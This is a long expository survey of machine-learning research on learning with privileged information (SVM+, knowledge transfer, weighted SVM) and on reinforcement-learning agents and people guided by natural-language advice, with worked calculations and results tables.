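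### Where "300 instead of 100,000" comes from

Nautilus reports that a learning process that might have needed 100,000 samples might now need only 300. Vapnik's theory contains almost the same numbers.

The theory limits how far a classifier's error on new examples can exceed its error in training. The limit depends on n, the number of training examples, and on h, a measure of the richness of the set of rules the learner chooses from. Formally, h is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two classes in every possible way. For straight lines on a plane, h is 3, because a line can separate three suitably placed points however they are labelled, but any four points have at least one labelling that no line can separate.

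If some rule in the set classifies all the training data correctly, the limit shrinks in proportion to h/n. If none does, it shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to √(h/n). With h = 10 and n = 1,000, the first expression is 0.01 and the second is 0.1.

Vapnik and Izmailov suspect that the slacks cause the difference, because a learner that can't separate the data has to estimate n of them. To check this, they consider an imaginary teacher who supplies the exact slack of each example under the best rule. With this teacher, the limit falls from order √(h/n) to order h/n, even though no rule fits all the data.

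Real teachers don't know the slacks, so the learner has to estimate them from the teacher's descriptions. The guarantee for such a learner has two parts. The first is of order (h + k)/n, where h is the richness of the set of classification rules and k is that of the set of slack formulas, and it shrinks quickly as n grows. The second is the share of examples for which the learned formula gives a slack above 1, which amounts to predicting a mistake. In standard situations, this share approaches its best value only at order √(k/n), so the usual benefit is replacing √(h/n) with √(k/n). If the slack formulas are a quarter as rich as the classification rules and can still describe the slacks well, the learner needs roughly a quarter as many examples.

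The much larger improvement, from √(h/n) to h/n, requires descriptions for which the slack formula can be learned quickly. In *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, Pechyony and Vapnik (2010) set out conditions on the teacher's information under which a related algorithm learns much faster. But a given teacher may not meet such conditions, and Vapnik and Izmailov offer only a "guess" that a sufficiently intelligent one can.

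The magazine's figures are almost certainly rounded from Vapnik's comparison of the two rates. He sums up the difference as n examples against √n, "i.e. 100,000 and 320; or 1000 and 32" (the square root of 100,000 is about 316). Vapnik and Izmailov repeat the first pair as a comparison of limits. The digit experiment can't have measured the magazine's figures, because Pavlovitch described only 100 training images.

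The figure of 316 is optimistic even in theory. Setting √(h/100,000) equal to h/n gives n = √(100,000 × h), which is 316 only when h is 1. A linear rule for 100 pixels has h = 101, which makes n about 3,200. That would still be a large saving, but the theory also leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which could differ between the two cases.

### Predicting the description from the image

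In SVM+, the descriptions affect which errors the learner tolerates in training. Vapnik and Izmailov also propose a more direct use of them, which they call knowledge transfer:

1. Train one classifier on the teacher's descriptions alone.
2. Break its rule into a small number of parts. In the simplest version these are just the most useful attributes.
3. For each part, train a function that predicts its value from the ordinary input.
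4. Train the final classifier on these predicted values, with or without the ordinary input.

For the digits, the classifier would learn to estimate from the pixels how tilted a digit is and whether it has two parts, then use those estimates to help classify new images. The content of the teacher's description would then influence classification at test time, even though the teacher would be absent.

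This can help only if the descriptions support a more accurate rule than the ordinary input does with the same number of examples. Each part of that rule must also be easier to learn from the ordinary input than the whole. Vapnik and Izmailov give the example of a pathologist who describes cancer biopsies in terms of a few types of cell and how they spread. This vocabulary is useless for recognising faces, but it allows a simple rule for cancer, whereas a rule in pixels has to be chosen from a much richer set of possible rules. Vapnik and Izmailov expect no gain when the rule for descriptions is a single weighted sum, because the sum is then its only part, and predicting it from pixels is generally as hard as the original problem.

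They also tested the method on detecting ground targets in aerial video. A low-resolution, wide-view camera supplied 15 features, and a high-resolution camera supplied 116 more that were available only during training. With 192 training examples, the most they tried, knowledge transfer closed almost 70% of the gap between a classifier limited to the wide-view camera and one that also had the high-resolution features during testing. Its error rate was still twice that of the classifier with the high-resolution features. If both figures refer to the same training size, the method cut the wide-view classifier's errors by slightly more than half.

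Vapnik also reports some large gains for SVM+. In 77 comparisons between protein families, the classifier had to use amino-acid sequences, with the proteins' three-dimensional structures as privileged information. SVM+ reduced the error rate in 66 comparisons, and by a factor of at least 1.6 in 39 of those. The rate fell from 43.3% to 6.7% for one pair of families, but stayed at 36.2% for another.

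These results are the best evidence for privileged information, since they involve real data and sizeable effects. They are weak evidence about language, because the additional information came from cameras and molecular structures, and nobody had to put it into words or turn words into grades.

### One weight for each example

Lapin and colleagues asked what the grades contribute to SVM+ and found an answer in a much simpler algorithm, the weighted SVM. It uses no privileged information. Someone assigns each training example a weight cᵢ, and the algorithm minimises

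½‖w‖² + Σ cᵢ ξᵢ

subject to the ordinary SVM's constraints, so that slack costs more on an example with a large weight. They proved that for every SVM+ solution there is a set of weights that gives the weighted SVM the same solution. (The constant b can differ slightly where the weighted problem allows several values.) They also confirmed this on the digits. In that experiment, 100 weights can therefore reproduce the effect of 2,100 grades.

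So a description can influence SVM+ only by changing how much each training image counts. A high grade for aggressiveness may raise or lower the weight of a five, but it can't show the learner which stroke looks aggressive. Lapin and colleagues still needed the grades to compute the SVM+ solution from which they calculated the weights, but the same weights from any other source would work exactly as well. The proof doesn't cover the knowledge transfer method, which gives the classifier new features that weights can't supply.

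The reverse doesn't hold, because SVM+ can't reach some solutions of the weighted SVM. In any SVM+ solution, the equivalent weights tend to be larger on hard examples, so the weighted average slack is at least as large as the plain average. Lapin and colleagues give a counterexample with three points on a line, at 1, 2 and 3, labelled plus, minus and plus. With weights of 4, 6 and 2, the weighted SVM classifies the first two correctly and misclassifies the third, which has a slack of 4. The weighted average slack is 0.67 and the plain average is 1.33, so SVM+ couldn't produce this rule whatever grades it was given. A teacher who knew that the third point was an outlier would have no way to convey this through SVM+.

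If SVM+ needs only a weight for each image, a teacher might supply the weights without metaphors. Lapin and colleagues asked three people to rate the 100 training digits on a five-point scale, from definitely one digit to definitely the other. They collected 16 ratings per digit and gave ambiguous digits less weight. On the original images, this weighting helped only when the training set was small. When the researchers added eight copies of each digit, each shifted one pixel in a different direction, the weighted SVM did at least as well as an ordinary one at every training set size and came fairly close to SVM+.

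A quick judgement of legibility may therefore help a classifier nearly as much as a poem and 21 grades. But the two seem to work differently. The ratings reduced the weight of doubtful digits, whereas SVM+ tends to emphasise hard ones, so the poems don't seem to have acted simply as legibility ratings.

### Neural networks and the 2024 critique

Later researchers applied privileged information to neural networks. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, argue that neither theory nor experiment shows that the information reaches the final model in realistic conditions. They object that the theoretical argument for the fast rate relies on demanding conditions about the teacher's explanations and applies only to SVMs and closely related rules. They tested two methods that came after SVM+.

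One is generalised distillation, in which a "teacher" network learns from both the ordinary input and the privileged information. A "student" network receives only the ordinary input and learns partly from the true labels and partly by imitating the teacher's probabilities. In an artificial task with 50 input features, the privileged information was each example's exact distance from the boundary between the classes, before random noise was added. Provodin and colleagues repeated this experiment with more data and found the following accuracies.

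| Training examples | Student with an informed teacher | No privileged information |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 87% |
| 500 | 95% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 95% |

They emphasise that the advantage wears off, but the gain in learning speed is impressive, because the student does as well with 200 examples as the other network does with 2,000. The trouble is that the student learns from the distance to the boundary, which is close to what Vapnik and Izmailov's imaginary teacher supplies, and a person describing pictures doesn't have that information.

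A result on MNIST was less robust. The teacher learned from full 28 × 28 images and the student from 7 × 7 versions, with 300 or 500 training examples. The original researchers stopped after 50 passes through the data, when the student was ahead of a network with no teacher. When Provodin and colleagues trained for longer, the lead disappeared. Using a teacher hadn't saved computation either, because the teacher needed 50 passes of its own.

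The other method, TRAM, trains a network with two outputs that share their early layers. One output receives the privileged information and helps to shape the shared layers. The other learns to use those layers without the information, and it is the only output used at test time. Its inventors reported that TRAM helps a network cope with unreliable labels when the privileged information identifies which ones came from careless annotators. Provodin and colleagues replaced this information with zeros and got identical performance, so any benefit in that experiment came from the network's architecture rather than from information about the annotators.

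They also tried both methods on four real datasets, predicting whether shoppers would buy, who had heart disease, which asteroids were hazardous, and who smoked or drank. For the shoppers, for example, the privileged information was which products they had clicked on or put in the basket. The first two rows below give a ranking score on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the other two give percentage accuracy.

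| Task | No privileged information | Distillation | TRAM | Privileged information at the test too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | 63.13 | 62.88 | 62.89 | 73.23 |
| Heart disease | 61.64 | 61.11 | 61.62 | 67.38 |
| Asteroids | 90.28 | 90.29 | 90.26 | 91.35 |
| Smoking and drinking | 69.05 | 69.09 | 66.54 | 73.08 |

The last column shows that the information was useful. But neither method beat the plain network by more than 0.04 points, and TRAM did clearly worse on smoking and drinking.

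These were arguably the wrong conditions for testing privileged information. The three health and asteroid datasets contain between about 90,000 and 900,000 records, while Vapnik and his colleagues were mainly interested in learning from few examples, where the artificial task did show a benefit. None of the four tests used SVM+, knowledge transfer in Vapnik and Izmailov's sense, or descriptions written by a person. Provodin and colleagues say they haven't ruled out transfer. Their results are strong evidence against expecting it from these two methods when data are plentiful, but they provide little evidence about the poems.

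### Testing whether the meaning mattered

The experiment with zeros is still a good template for testing the poems. As with advice to a game player, an improvement from a teacher's words doesn't show that the learner used their meaning. The improvement may come from the extra settings to tune or a change in the model's structure. Researchers test language models with generic instructions for the same reason.

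An obvious control for SVM+ is to replace the real attributes with random ones. Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla (2014) ask in the subtitle of *Exploring some practical issues of SVM+* whether the privileged information is really what helps. Provodin and colleagues say that the paper discusses experiments on SVM+ "that yield identical results to the regular" SVM when the privileged information is randomly generated features. Such a result doesn't count for or against the poems unless the real grades are also tested on the same images. If the real grades reduce errors and random ones make no difference, the real grades must contain something useful, but if they do no better than random ones, they don't.

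Much of a description's meaning has no effect on SVM+. If Pavlovitch had reversed the scale for aggressiveness, giving 0 to the fiercest digits and 2 to the gentlest, SVM+ would have reversed the sign of one coefficient, adjusted the constant d and arrived at exactly the same classifier. The version with a Gaussian kernel, which Lapin and colleagues used, would also produce the same classifier, because it depends only on how far apart the grades are. The algorithm uses the pattern of grades, that is, which digits the teacher graded alike. Pavlovitch needed the meaning of "aggressive" to decide which digits deserved the word.

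In SVM+, the labels provide the answer, so a teacher whose grades are consistently reversed does no harm. This may explain a remark in Nautilus that Vapnik wasn't certain the teacher has to be right, although consistency seemed to matter. In Xu and colleagues' theory, a consistently wrong teacher does mislead the learner, because each comment is evidence about the answer.

A more demanding control would shuffle the grades within each class, so that each five gets the grades of another five and each eight those of another eight. The range of the grades, their relation to the two classes and the number of settings would stay the same. If the gain disappeared, the grades must have contained information about individual images. To find out whether this information was metaphorical, researchers could compare the full set of grades with tilt, two-part-ness and other plain facts about shape, and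 with legibility ratings from the same person. They would also need a second teacher, since Pavlovitch wrote both the poems and the yin-yang descriptions, and what she noticed in the handwriting may have mattered more than the words she chose.

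## Game-playing agents given human advice

A classifier is given the right answer for every training example, so it can learn without most of the meaning in a teacher's words. A game-playing agent has to find good moves by trying them, and advice changes which moves it tries and therefore what it can learn. The experiments below differ in where the advice enters this process. Most of them date from 2004 to 2022 and used agents that began with little or no knowledge of language. Their scores are now outdated, but several of the same problems appear in a 2025 study.

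### Rules that change the value of an action

In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (2004), Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues advised players in a simulated robot soccer game. On a pitch 20 metres square, three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers. A keeper with the ball can hold it or pass to one of two teammates. The keepers earn a constant reward for every time step they keep possession, so an action's value is roughly how much longer the episode will last if a keeper chooses it.

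Each piece of advice is a rule with a condition and an action, such as "if no opponent is within 8 metres, hold the ball". When the condition is true, the program gives the action a bonus of 2.0, or a penalty of 2.0 if the rule advises against it. The keeper chooses between actions by adding these bonuses and penalties to the values it has learned.

The keeper can also learn to override a rule, because learning adjusts the total. Suppose holding is worth 8, passing is worth 9, and the keeper has learned both values correctly. A rule in favour of holding adds 2 to the total for holding, making it 10, so the keeper holds. It finds that episodes end sooner than a value of 10 implies, and lowers the learned part from 8 to 6, which brings the total back to 8. The keeper then passes again, although the rule is still active.

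By the same arithmetic, removing good advice could leave this agent worse off than one that never had any. If holding is really worth 10, the learned part should settle at 8, because the rule supplies the other 2. Without the rule, the keeper would value holding at 8 and passing at 9, so it would pass. Kuhlmann and colleagues kept each rule active throughout training, so their experiments don't test this.

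Kuhlmann and colleagues ran five trials with each of four rules and five with no advice. With the rule about holding, the keepers consistently kept the ball for longer, but they didn't learn faster, which surprised the researchers. A rule to pass to a teammate in an undefended quarter of the pitch gave the same result. A rule to pass along open lanes helped less, and a rule against passing along the edges gave no consistent benefit. With several rules active at once, the keepers usually did better than with none but worse than with a single rule. The researchers suggest that rules recommending different actions may have cancelled each other out.

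In these trials, the researchers wrote the keepers' rules in a formal coaching language rather than English. They separately trained a program to translate English into that language, using 500 statements paired with translations, and it got about a third of new sentences completely right. The soccer results therefore apply to advice that a person has already turned into an accurate rule. The researchers also gave the players all-round vision so that the players' program could always determine whether a rule's condition was true.

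### Advice that competes with experience

Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, leaves the agent's values alone. It treats the adviser as a second policy and multiplies the two sets of action probabilities:

π(a) = π_E(a) × π_A(a) / Σ π_E(b) × π_A(b)

where π_E(a) is the probability that the agent's experience gives to action a in the current state, π_A(a) is the probability based on the advice, and the sum runs over all available actions b, so that the results add up to 1.

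Suppose there are four possible moves and the advice favours going left.

| Move | Advice | Experience at first | Combined | Experience later | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.066 |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.915 |
| Up | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Down | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

At first the agent knows nothing, so the combined policy is the same as the adviser's. Later, the agent's experience gives going right a probability of 0.97. Multiplying by the adviser's probabilities gives 0.97 × 0.10 = 0.097 for right and 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007 for left, so the agent goes right about 92% of the time. The advice loses influence in each state as evidence builds up there, so nobody has to decide when to withdraw it.

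How soon this happens depends on how certain the adviser's probabilities are. If the advice also assigns 0.97 to its recommended move and 0.01 to each of the others, left and right tie at 0.495. If it assigns 0 to going right, the product for that move is 0 whatever the agent learns. A model of a human adviser therefore has to allow for the adviser being wrong.

Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, adapted the method to Frogger, an arcade game about crossing a busy road. They used 1,935 of people's written explanations of moves in the game. One network learned to write advice for a given screen, and a second learned to turn the screen and the advice into a score for each move. They combined the scores in a weighted sum, α × (advice scores) + (1 − α) × (experience scores), instead of multiplying them. They lowered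 α by 0.2 every 2,000 episodes, whether or not the agent had learned anything better than the advice, so the advice had no influence from about episode 6,000.

With frequent rewards for progress, advice sped up learning. The advised agent soon played reasonably well, while an agent without advice struggled for the first 3,000 episodes before eventually matching it. When the only rewards were 400 points for reaching the goal and −20 for dying, the unadvised agent learned to stand still. The advised agent reached the goal and continued to do so after the advice had stopped, so its own policy no longer needed the advice. But the examples probably included people's moves as well as their words, and Tasrin and colleagues didn't test whether a network trained on the moves alone would have helped just as much.

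*Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) gave the adviser much more power. The advice "go right" works like a push on an object subject to friction: the agent goes right for a set number of steps, then returns to choosing its own actions. It also stores the advice for the states it passes through and follows it again whenever it returns to them. Only a new command from a person can overwrite stored advice, so the agent can't learn from experience to stop following it.

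Krening and Feigh tested the agent in a game in which it must reach an injured person and take him to an exit during a radiation leak. The advice came from a simulated adviser, and each command lasted five steps. The commands "down" and "right" were enough for the agent to finish in 10 steps and score 102 in every episode, including the first. Four commands sent it along a safer route that took 12 steps and scored 100. Krening and Feigh count this as a success despite the lower score, because they want people to be able to choose how an agent does its task.

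When the simulated adviser offered advice on a random 20% of steps, an agent that followed each command for five steps did better at first than one that followed it for a single step, but ended with a lower score. The five-step agent had stored commands for places next to walls and kept walking into the walls. Krening and Feigh expect that a human adviser would have quickly corrected this.

They then asked 24 people to train both this agent and a policy-shaping agent, in random order. In an earlier version of the paper, Krening (2018) lists a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran among them, and no machine learning experts. The participants directed the new agent with the words "up", "down", "left" and "right", and praised or criticised the policy-shaping agent in their own words. The new agent earned more reward (p < 0.001), took fewer steps (p = 0.004) and needed less of the person's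 time (p < 0.001). Participants also found it less frustrating (p = 0.005). The number of comments didn't differ significantly (p = 0.26). Here p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two agents were equivalent.

A direction narrows the agent's options more than a criticism does, so equal numbers of comments don't provide equal amounts of information. The policy-shaping agent also relied on a program trained on film reviews to decide whether a comment was positive. The trial is good evidence that people prefer giving directions to giving criticism, and that they get better results that way, but it doesn't show which rule for combining advice with experience is better.

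### Commands as subgoals, and a manual

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, jump to a rope and avoid a skull to reach a key and earn the first points. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017) trained an ordinary agent on more than 200 million frames, and it still scored 0. They then gave another agent a list of commands. The 21 commands for the first room start with "Climb down the ladder" and "Jump to the rope", and the ninth is "Get the key".

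The agent receives the current command as part of its input. A separate network takes two consecutive frames and estimates whether the agent has carried out the command. If it has, the program gives the agent a small extra reward and moves on to the next command, so the agent receives a series of rewards on the way to a distant one.

After 10 million frames, the instructed agent scored 500, while the best of seven other methods scored 76.4. After 60 million, it scored 3,500, compared with 2,500 for the leader of a public ranking that didn't record how long agents had trained. Kaplan and colleagues warn that these comparisons are not like for like, since only their agent had instructions. Another agent, which had no instructions but received a bonus reward for exploration, had got as far through the rooms as the instructed agent after 10 million frames, and had reached a score of 6,600 after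 100 million.

The language may have contributed little in the first room. In an earlier test, Kaplan and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching places they had specified by hand, without using language, and it got out of the room with an average score of 400. Commands are more useful when they carry over to other rooms. The network that judged whether commands had been completed made almost no errors in the second room, even when the researchers left that room out of its training. They also noticed that the agent took a long time to learn to climb down its first ladder but often managed later ones at the first attempt.

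Subgoals that help an agent early in training can also hurt it later. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, Kaplan and colleagues added a reward for keeping the paddle under the ball and a penalty for losing a life. After about 1.5 million frames, the agent scored more than three times as much as one without these additions. Their scores were level after about 4.6 million frames, and the agent with the extra rewards was behind after about 12.8 million. In later rounds the ball moves faster than the paddle, so trying to stay under it is less useful. An extra reward that shrinks over time, as in Najar and Chetouani's formula, might have kept the early gain without the later loss.

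Some written advice, such as a game manual, isn't addressed to a particular learner. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan et al., 2014) describes an agent that uses the official manual of Civilization II, a strategy game with an immense number of possible actions. The agent chooses moves by simulating how the game might continue. In full-length games, it performed 34% better than a similar agent without the manual and won over 65% of games against the game's built-in opponent. It did better still when it used the structure of the manual's sentences. These figures measure strength of play, not learning speed. The agent also has to work out which sentences matter in the current position, which is the difficulty Bar-Hillel raised about McCarthy's Advice Taker.

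### Comments that turn failures into examples

An agent that fails to reach one goal has often reached another. *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to train agents in a three-dimensional room full of objects, with instructions such as "Go to the green torch". Suppose the instruction is to go to the armour and the agent ends up at a blue torch. A teacher says that the agent has carried out "Go to the blue torch". The program stores the attempt a second time with this as the instruction and a reward of 1, so the agent can learn from it as a success. The teacher also describes goals the agent did not reach, and the program stores these as failures.

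Chan and colleagues use "advice" for comments that are really language feedback. The teacher was a program, not a person, and had access to the game's internal state.

On a task with five objects, the comments mainly improved learning speed. Agents with comments succeeded in 69% of attempts after 8 million frames and 83% after 16 million. Without comments, the figures were 40% and 73%, so the comments saved nearly half the frames needed to reach about 70%. On harder tasks, they made the difference between learning and hardly learning at all:

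| Task | No comments | Comments, instructions in words | Comments, instructions as arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one object out of seven | 8% | 80% | 80% |
| Reach two named objects out of five | 12% | 97% | 24% |

The last column is a control for the effect of language. These agents received the same kind of comments, but each instruction was a separate code that shared no words with the others. For single objects, codes worked as well as words, so the benefit there came entirely from relabelling the failures. For pairs of objects, words worked far better, because an agent that knows "blue torch" from one instruction can use it in another. The agents that used words also succeeded in 83% of attempts with pairs they hadn't met in training.

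When the teacher stopped commenting after the first 1% of frames, the agents learned the single-object task about as well as they did with comments throughout. Chan and colleagues ran each condition with only two random starting points, but the differences on the harder tasks are too large for this to matter much.

### Distilling advice into a policy

*Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-phase method designed so that the final agent plays without advice.

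1. In grounding, the agent practises with advice in its input and earns a reward for following it. This produces a policy q(a | s, τ, c), which gives the probability of action a in state s, for task τ and advice c.
2. In improvement, a coach guides this policy through a new task. The program records the states and actions but removes the advice, then trains a second policy, π(a | s, τ), to choose the same actions.
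3. In evaluation, the second policy attempts the task alone.

The improvement phase trains the second policy to maximise the average of log π(a | s, τ) over the recorded steps. If the coached agent turned left at a junction, raising the probability of left from 0.25 to 0.9 raises the logarithm from −1.39 to −0.11. The second policy does not receive the advice, so it can raise this probability only by linking the turn to the junction and the task.

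The coach can name the next action, give a point to head for, or state a subgoal such as "Open the blue door". Agents learned to follow the simplest kinds of advice by trial and error, but some of the more abstract kinds were too hard to learn this way. Watkins and colleagues therefore used an agent that already followed simple advice to produce examples, then trained another agent on them to follow abstract advice.

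The researchers measured human effort in advice units, counting each piece of advice, demonstrated action or reward from a teacher as one unit. They admit this is a strong simplification. Over four test mazes, the best form of advice, with grounding included, needed about an eighth as many units as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as many as reinforcement learning with frequent rewards.

Reinforcement learning was slower than distillation but could perform better in the end. In two mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, it achieved nothing within the main experiment but became nearly perfect after a million units, while the distilled policy levelled off below that. The distilled policy imitates the coached agent, so it also learns that agent's misunderstandings.

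Evidence from human coaches is thin and doesn't involve language. In a study by Watkins and colleagues, the coaches were Berkeley researchers who gave advice by clicking points on a screen for 30 minutes. In BabyAI, a grid world with coloured doors, keys and balls, the agents they coached did slightly worse on average than agents trained on 30 minutes of demonstrations. Each condition had only two or three runs, and Watkins and colleagues call the results suggestive.

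The evaluation phase shows that the second policy has internalised guidance, because it succeeds with no advice available. But it has only internalised how to act in certain situations. If a coach told it to open the blue door, the instruction would have no effect, because the policy has no input for advice.

### The cost of teaching the vocabulary

Grounding has to be done only once. If it takes G units of effort, and advice then saves D units on each new task, the savings match the initial effort after G/D tasks. Watkins and colleagues reached this point after four mazes, but they estimate that the four-legged robot may need many more tasks than the three they tested. Grounding can also fail without anyone noticing. If there is a door in front of the agent whenever the coach tells it to open one, the agent may learn to respond to the door and ignore the words. About half of the BabyAI policies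 that followed abstract advice did badly on the test tasks and needed extra training.

Other studies require similar effort but leave it out of their learning curves. To train the network that judged whether a command had been carried out, Kaplan and colleagues played through the game several times and collected 15,000 labelled frames, with another 3,000 for checking. They also wrote a program to recognise objects on the screen. The 10 million frames reported for the score of 500 don't include any of this work. Their playthroughs were also complete demonstrations that an agent could have imitated directly. ACTRCE avoids hand labelling, but only because its teacher can read the game's internal state. Krening and Feigh's agent needs no grounding because the researchers fixed the meanings of its four words in advance, and it can't use any others.

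Language models make advice easier to use because they have already been trained on language. Xu and colleagues' agent could use comments in Battleship without first learning what a hit was, and Colas and colleagues' agents read messages from human players. These models required an enormous amount of training, but a user doesn't have to repeat it for each game.

### Hints from a language model in 2025

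In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, Jain and Grossmann (2025) used a language model, Llama3-70b, to advise agents learning BabyAI tasks from scratch. Every five steps, the model received a text map of the room, the agent's recent actions and the task, and recommended the next action. The agent received this recommendation as an extra input and could learn when to follow it.

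| Task | Frames to 50% success, no hints | With hints | Final success, no hints | With hints | With perfect hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 1,080,000 | 120,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a specified door | 475,000 | 400,000 | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | not reached | not reached | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

Jain and Grossmann conclude that the benefits of hints grow with task difficulty, but this is true only of final success, and the evidence is weak. Learning speed improved most on the easiest task, where hints cut the frames needed by a factor of nine, compared with 1.2 on the door task.

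The result on the hardest task also depends on the set-up. With a hint every ten steps instead of five, final success was 18.9%, barely above the 17.2% without hints. When the researchers added the text of the task to the agents' input, success was 20.4% with hints and 15.9% without. They don't report how much results varied between repeated runs, so the 12-point gain may be partly luck. They also didn't remove the hints after training, so it isn't clear how much the agents had learned to do on their own.

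Jain and Grossmann's agent left the hardest task mostly unsolved even with perfect hints from a planning program. It still had to choose four out of five actions itself. In another test, perfect subgoals, such as going to stand next to an object, did not improve its performance even on the easiest task. Subgoals did help in experiments by Kaplan and colleagues and by Watkins and colleagues, which rewarded agents for carrying out commands or following advice. Jain and Grossmann's agent instead had to work out what its hints meant while learning the task.

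The language model spares the adviser the work of grounding advice, but every hint requires a query. With one hint every five steps, 120,000 frames take about 24,000 queries and save 960,000 frames of practice, or 40 frames per query. On the door task, 400,000 frames take about 80,000 queries and save 75,000 frames, which is less than one frame per query. That saving does not justify the queries in a simulated game, where frames take little compute to generate. Jain and Grossmann name the cost of queries as their method's main limitation.

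### When an agent recovers from wrong advice

Jain and Grossmann checked 30 of the model's hints by hand and found that 73% recommended the best action, so an agent that always obeyed them would often go wrong. Krening, Harrison and colleagues deliberately tested bad advice in a version of Super Mario Bros. in *Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They attached each piece of advice to a type of object, as in "jump over chasms", because people rarely specify the exact distance or speed at which to jump. The agent follows the advice a set number of times wherever it meets the object, then relies on its own experience.

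After 400 trials, agents with the best human advice fell into chasms about 16% of the time, compared with 34% for both agents with no advice and agents with adversarial advice, meaning advice the researchers expected to earn as little reward as possible. The bad advice therefore reduced early reward somewhat but left no lasting disadvantage. Agents also learned where good advice applied. An agent advised to jump to the right near a Goomba, a walking enemy, learned to do so when the enemy was a moderate distance to its right but not when it was overhead.

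These agents recovered because the advice came to influence their choices less and because falling into a chasm is an immediate and obvious failure. Other designs lack one of these safeguards. Krening and Feigh's agent keeps following a stored command no matter how bad the results are, so a person has to notice the mistake and replace the command. In Watkins and colleagues' method, the final policy imitates whatever the coached agent did. In the trials with human coaches, however, the researchers distilled only successful attempts, which filters out advice that leads to failure but not advice that leads to a slow success.

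An agent may also recover more easily from a false recommendation than from a false warning. The rules in the soccer experiment, for example, add or subtract 2.0. Suppose an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 knows a move worth 1, and a false rule adds 2.0 to a move worth 0. Each time the agent tries the recommended move, that move's total falls by a tenth. After seven attempts the total is below 1, and the agent returns to the better move.

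Suppose a false rule subtracts 2.0 from an untried move that is really worth 1, while the agent's other moves are worth 0. The good move's total starts at −2 and takes 11 attempts to rise above 0. Until then, the agent chooses it only at random. If the agent makes a random choice on one visit in ten, with four moves available, the good move comes up about once in 40 visits, so recovery takes around 440 visits instead of seven. Good warnings can still be very valuable. Krening and colleagues found that adding warnings to advice about what to do roughly doubled their agents' reward. But an agent that heeds a warning collects little evidence about whether it is true, so designers who accept warnings from fallible people need to make sure the agent occasionally tests them.

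## People and machines given the same advice

People also have to learn from advisers who can be wrong, but they already know how to read when they start a new game. Colas and colleagues had people and a computer model learn the same unfamiliar video games, sometimes with the same written messages from earlier players.

### Ten games and three groups

Like the yellow-square game, the ten games hide their rules, but they have different goals. The player has to stay alive in *jaws*, protect green squares from attackers in *missileCommand*, and combine objects to make new ones in *relational*. The researchers recruited people online and randomly assigned 40 to each of three groups. One group played without advice, another read messages from earlier human players, and the third read messages from the model. Each person played five games, with 15 lives to complete four levels of each, so about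 20 people per group played each game. The researchers also ran the model 20 times in each condition, with the same messages.

After each game, people wrote advice for someone who had never played it. Writers received their reader's bonus on top of their own, which gave them a reason to write good advice. Readers knew that the message might contain mistakes. They could see it throughout the game, so the experiment measures how well players use advice but not how much they would retain without the message.

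The model received a list of objects with their colours and positions, while people looked at the screen. It had to wait four time steps after each move to imitate human reaction time. Each run of one game took between an hour and a day on a powerful graphics processor, whereas the median person finished the whole session in 49 minutes.

### How the model weighs a message

The model writes each possible set of rules as a short program, T, which specifies how each colour moves, what happens when two colours collide, and how the player wins or loses. It can run these programs to predict what would happen next. It judges them by the play so far, E, and the message, L, using Bayes' rule:

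P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

- P(T) is the prior, the probability of the rules before any evidence. It favours simple games. For example, any two kinds of object have only a 25% chance of affecting each other.
- P(E | T) measures how well the rules explain the play so far. The model goes back to an earlier moment, repeats the action it took and simulates the result 20 times. If a square vanished in the real game and vanishes in 15 of the 20 simulations, that event has a probability of 0.75.
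- P(L | T) is the probability that someone who believed these rules would write this exact message. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, supplies it. The researchers prompt it with a description of the rules and a request to advise a new player, then calculate how probable it finds the words of the real message.
- P(T | E, L) is the posterior, the probability of the rules given all the evidence. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products on the right still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

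Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.1 to yellow being deadly, and then reads a warning about yellow. A player who believed that yellow was deadly would write this warning with probability 0.2, and a player who believed it harmless with probability 0.01. The new probability that yellow is deadly is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.020 / 0.029 ≈ 0.69

A real language model would give any exact sentence a far smaller probability, but only the ratio matters, and here it is 20 to 1. If the player later touches yellow and survives, the probability that yellow is deadly falls again. If this event has a probability of 0.02 when yellow is deadly, to allow for a misreading of what happened, and 1 when it isn't, the probability that yellow is deadly falls to about 0.04, so one clear experience can outweigh the warning.

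The model can't apply this formula to every possible set of rules, because a game with just five objects has more than 10²⁰. Instead, it keeps 20 candidate sets and repeatedly tries changing one rule in each. The message also guides this search. The language model uses it to answer multiple-choice questions, such as what happens when the player touches yellow, and the answers make some changes more likely. Without this guidance, messages raised the model's score by 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines speed and levels completed. The guidance added another 0.058, so most of the benefit came from finding good candidates rather than judging them.

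### What the advice changed

Human-written advice reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for people (44%) and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model (50%). On the combined score, however, people gained three times as much as the model, which had less room to improve because it already did well without advice.

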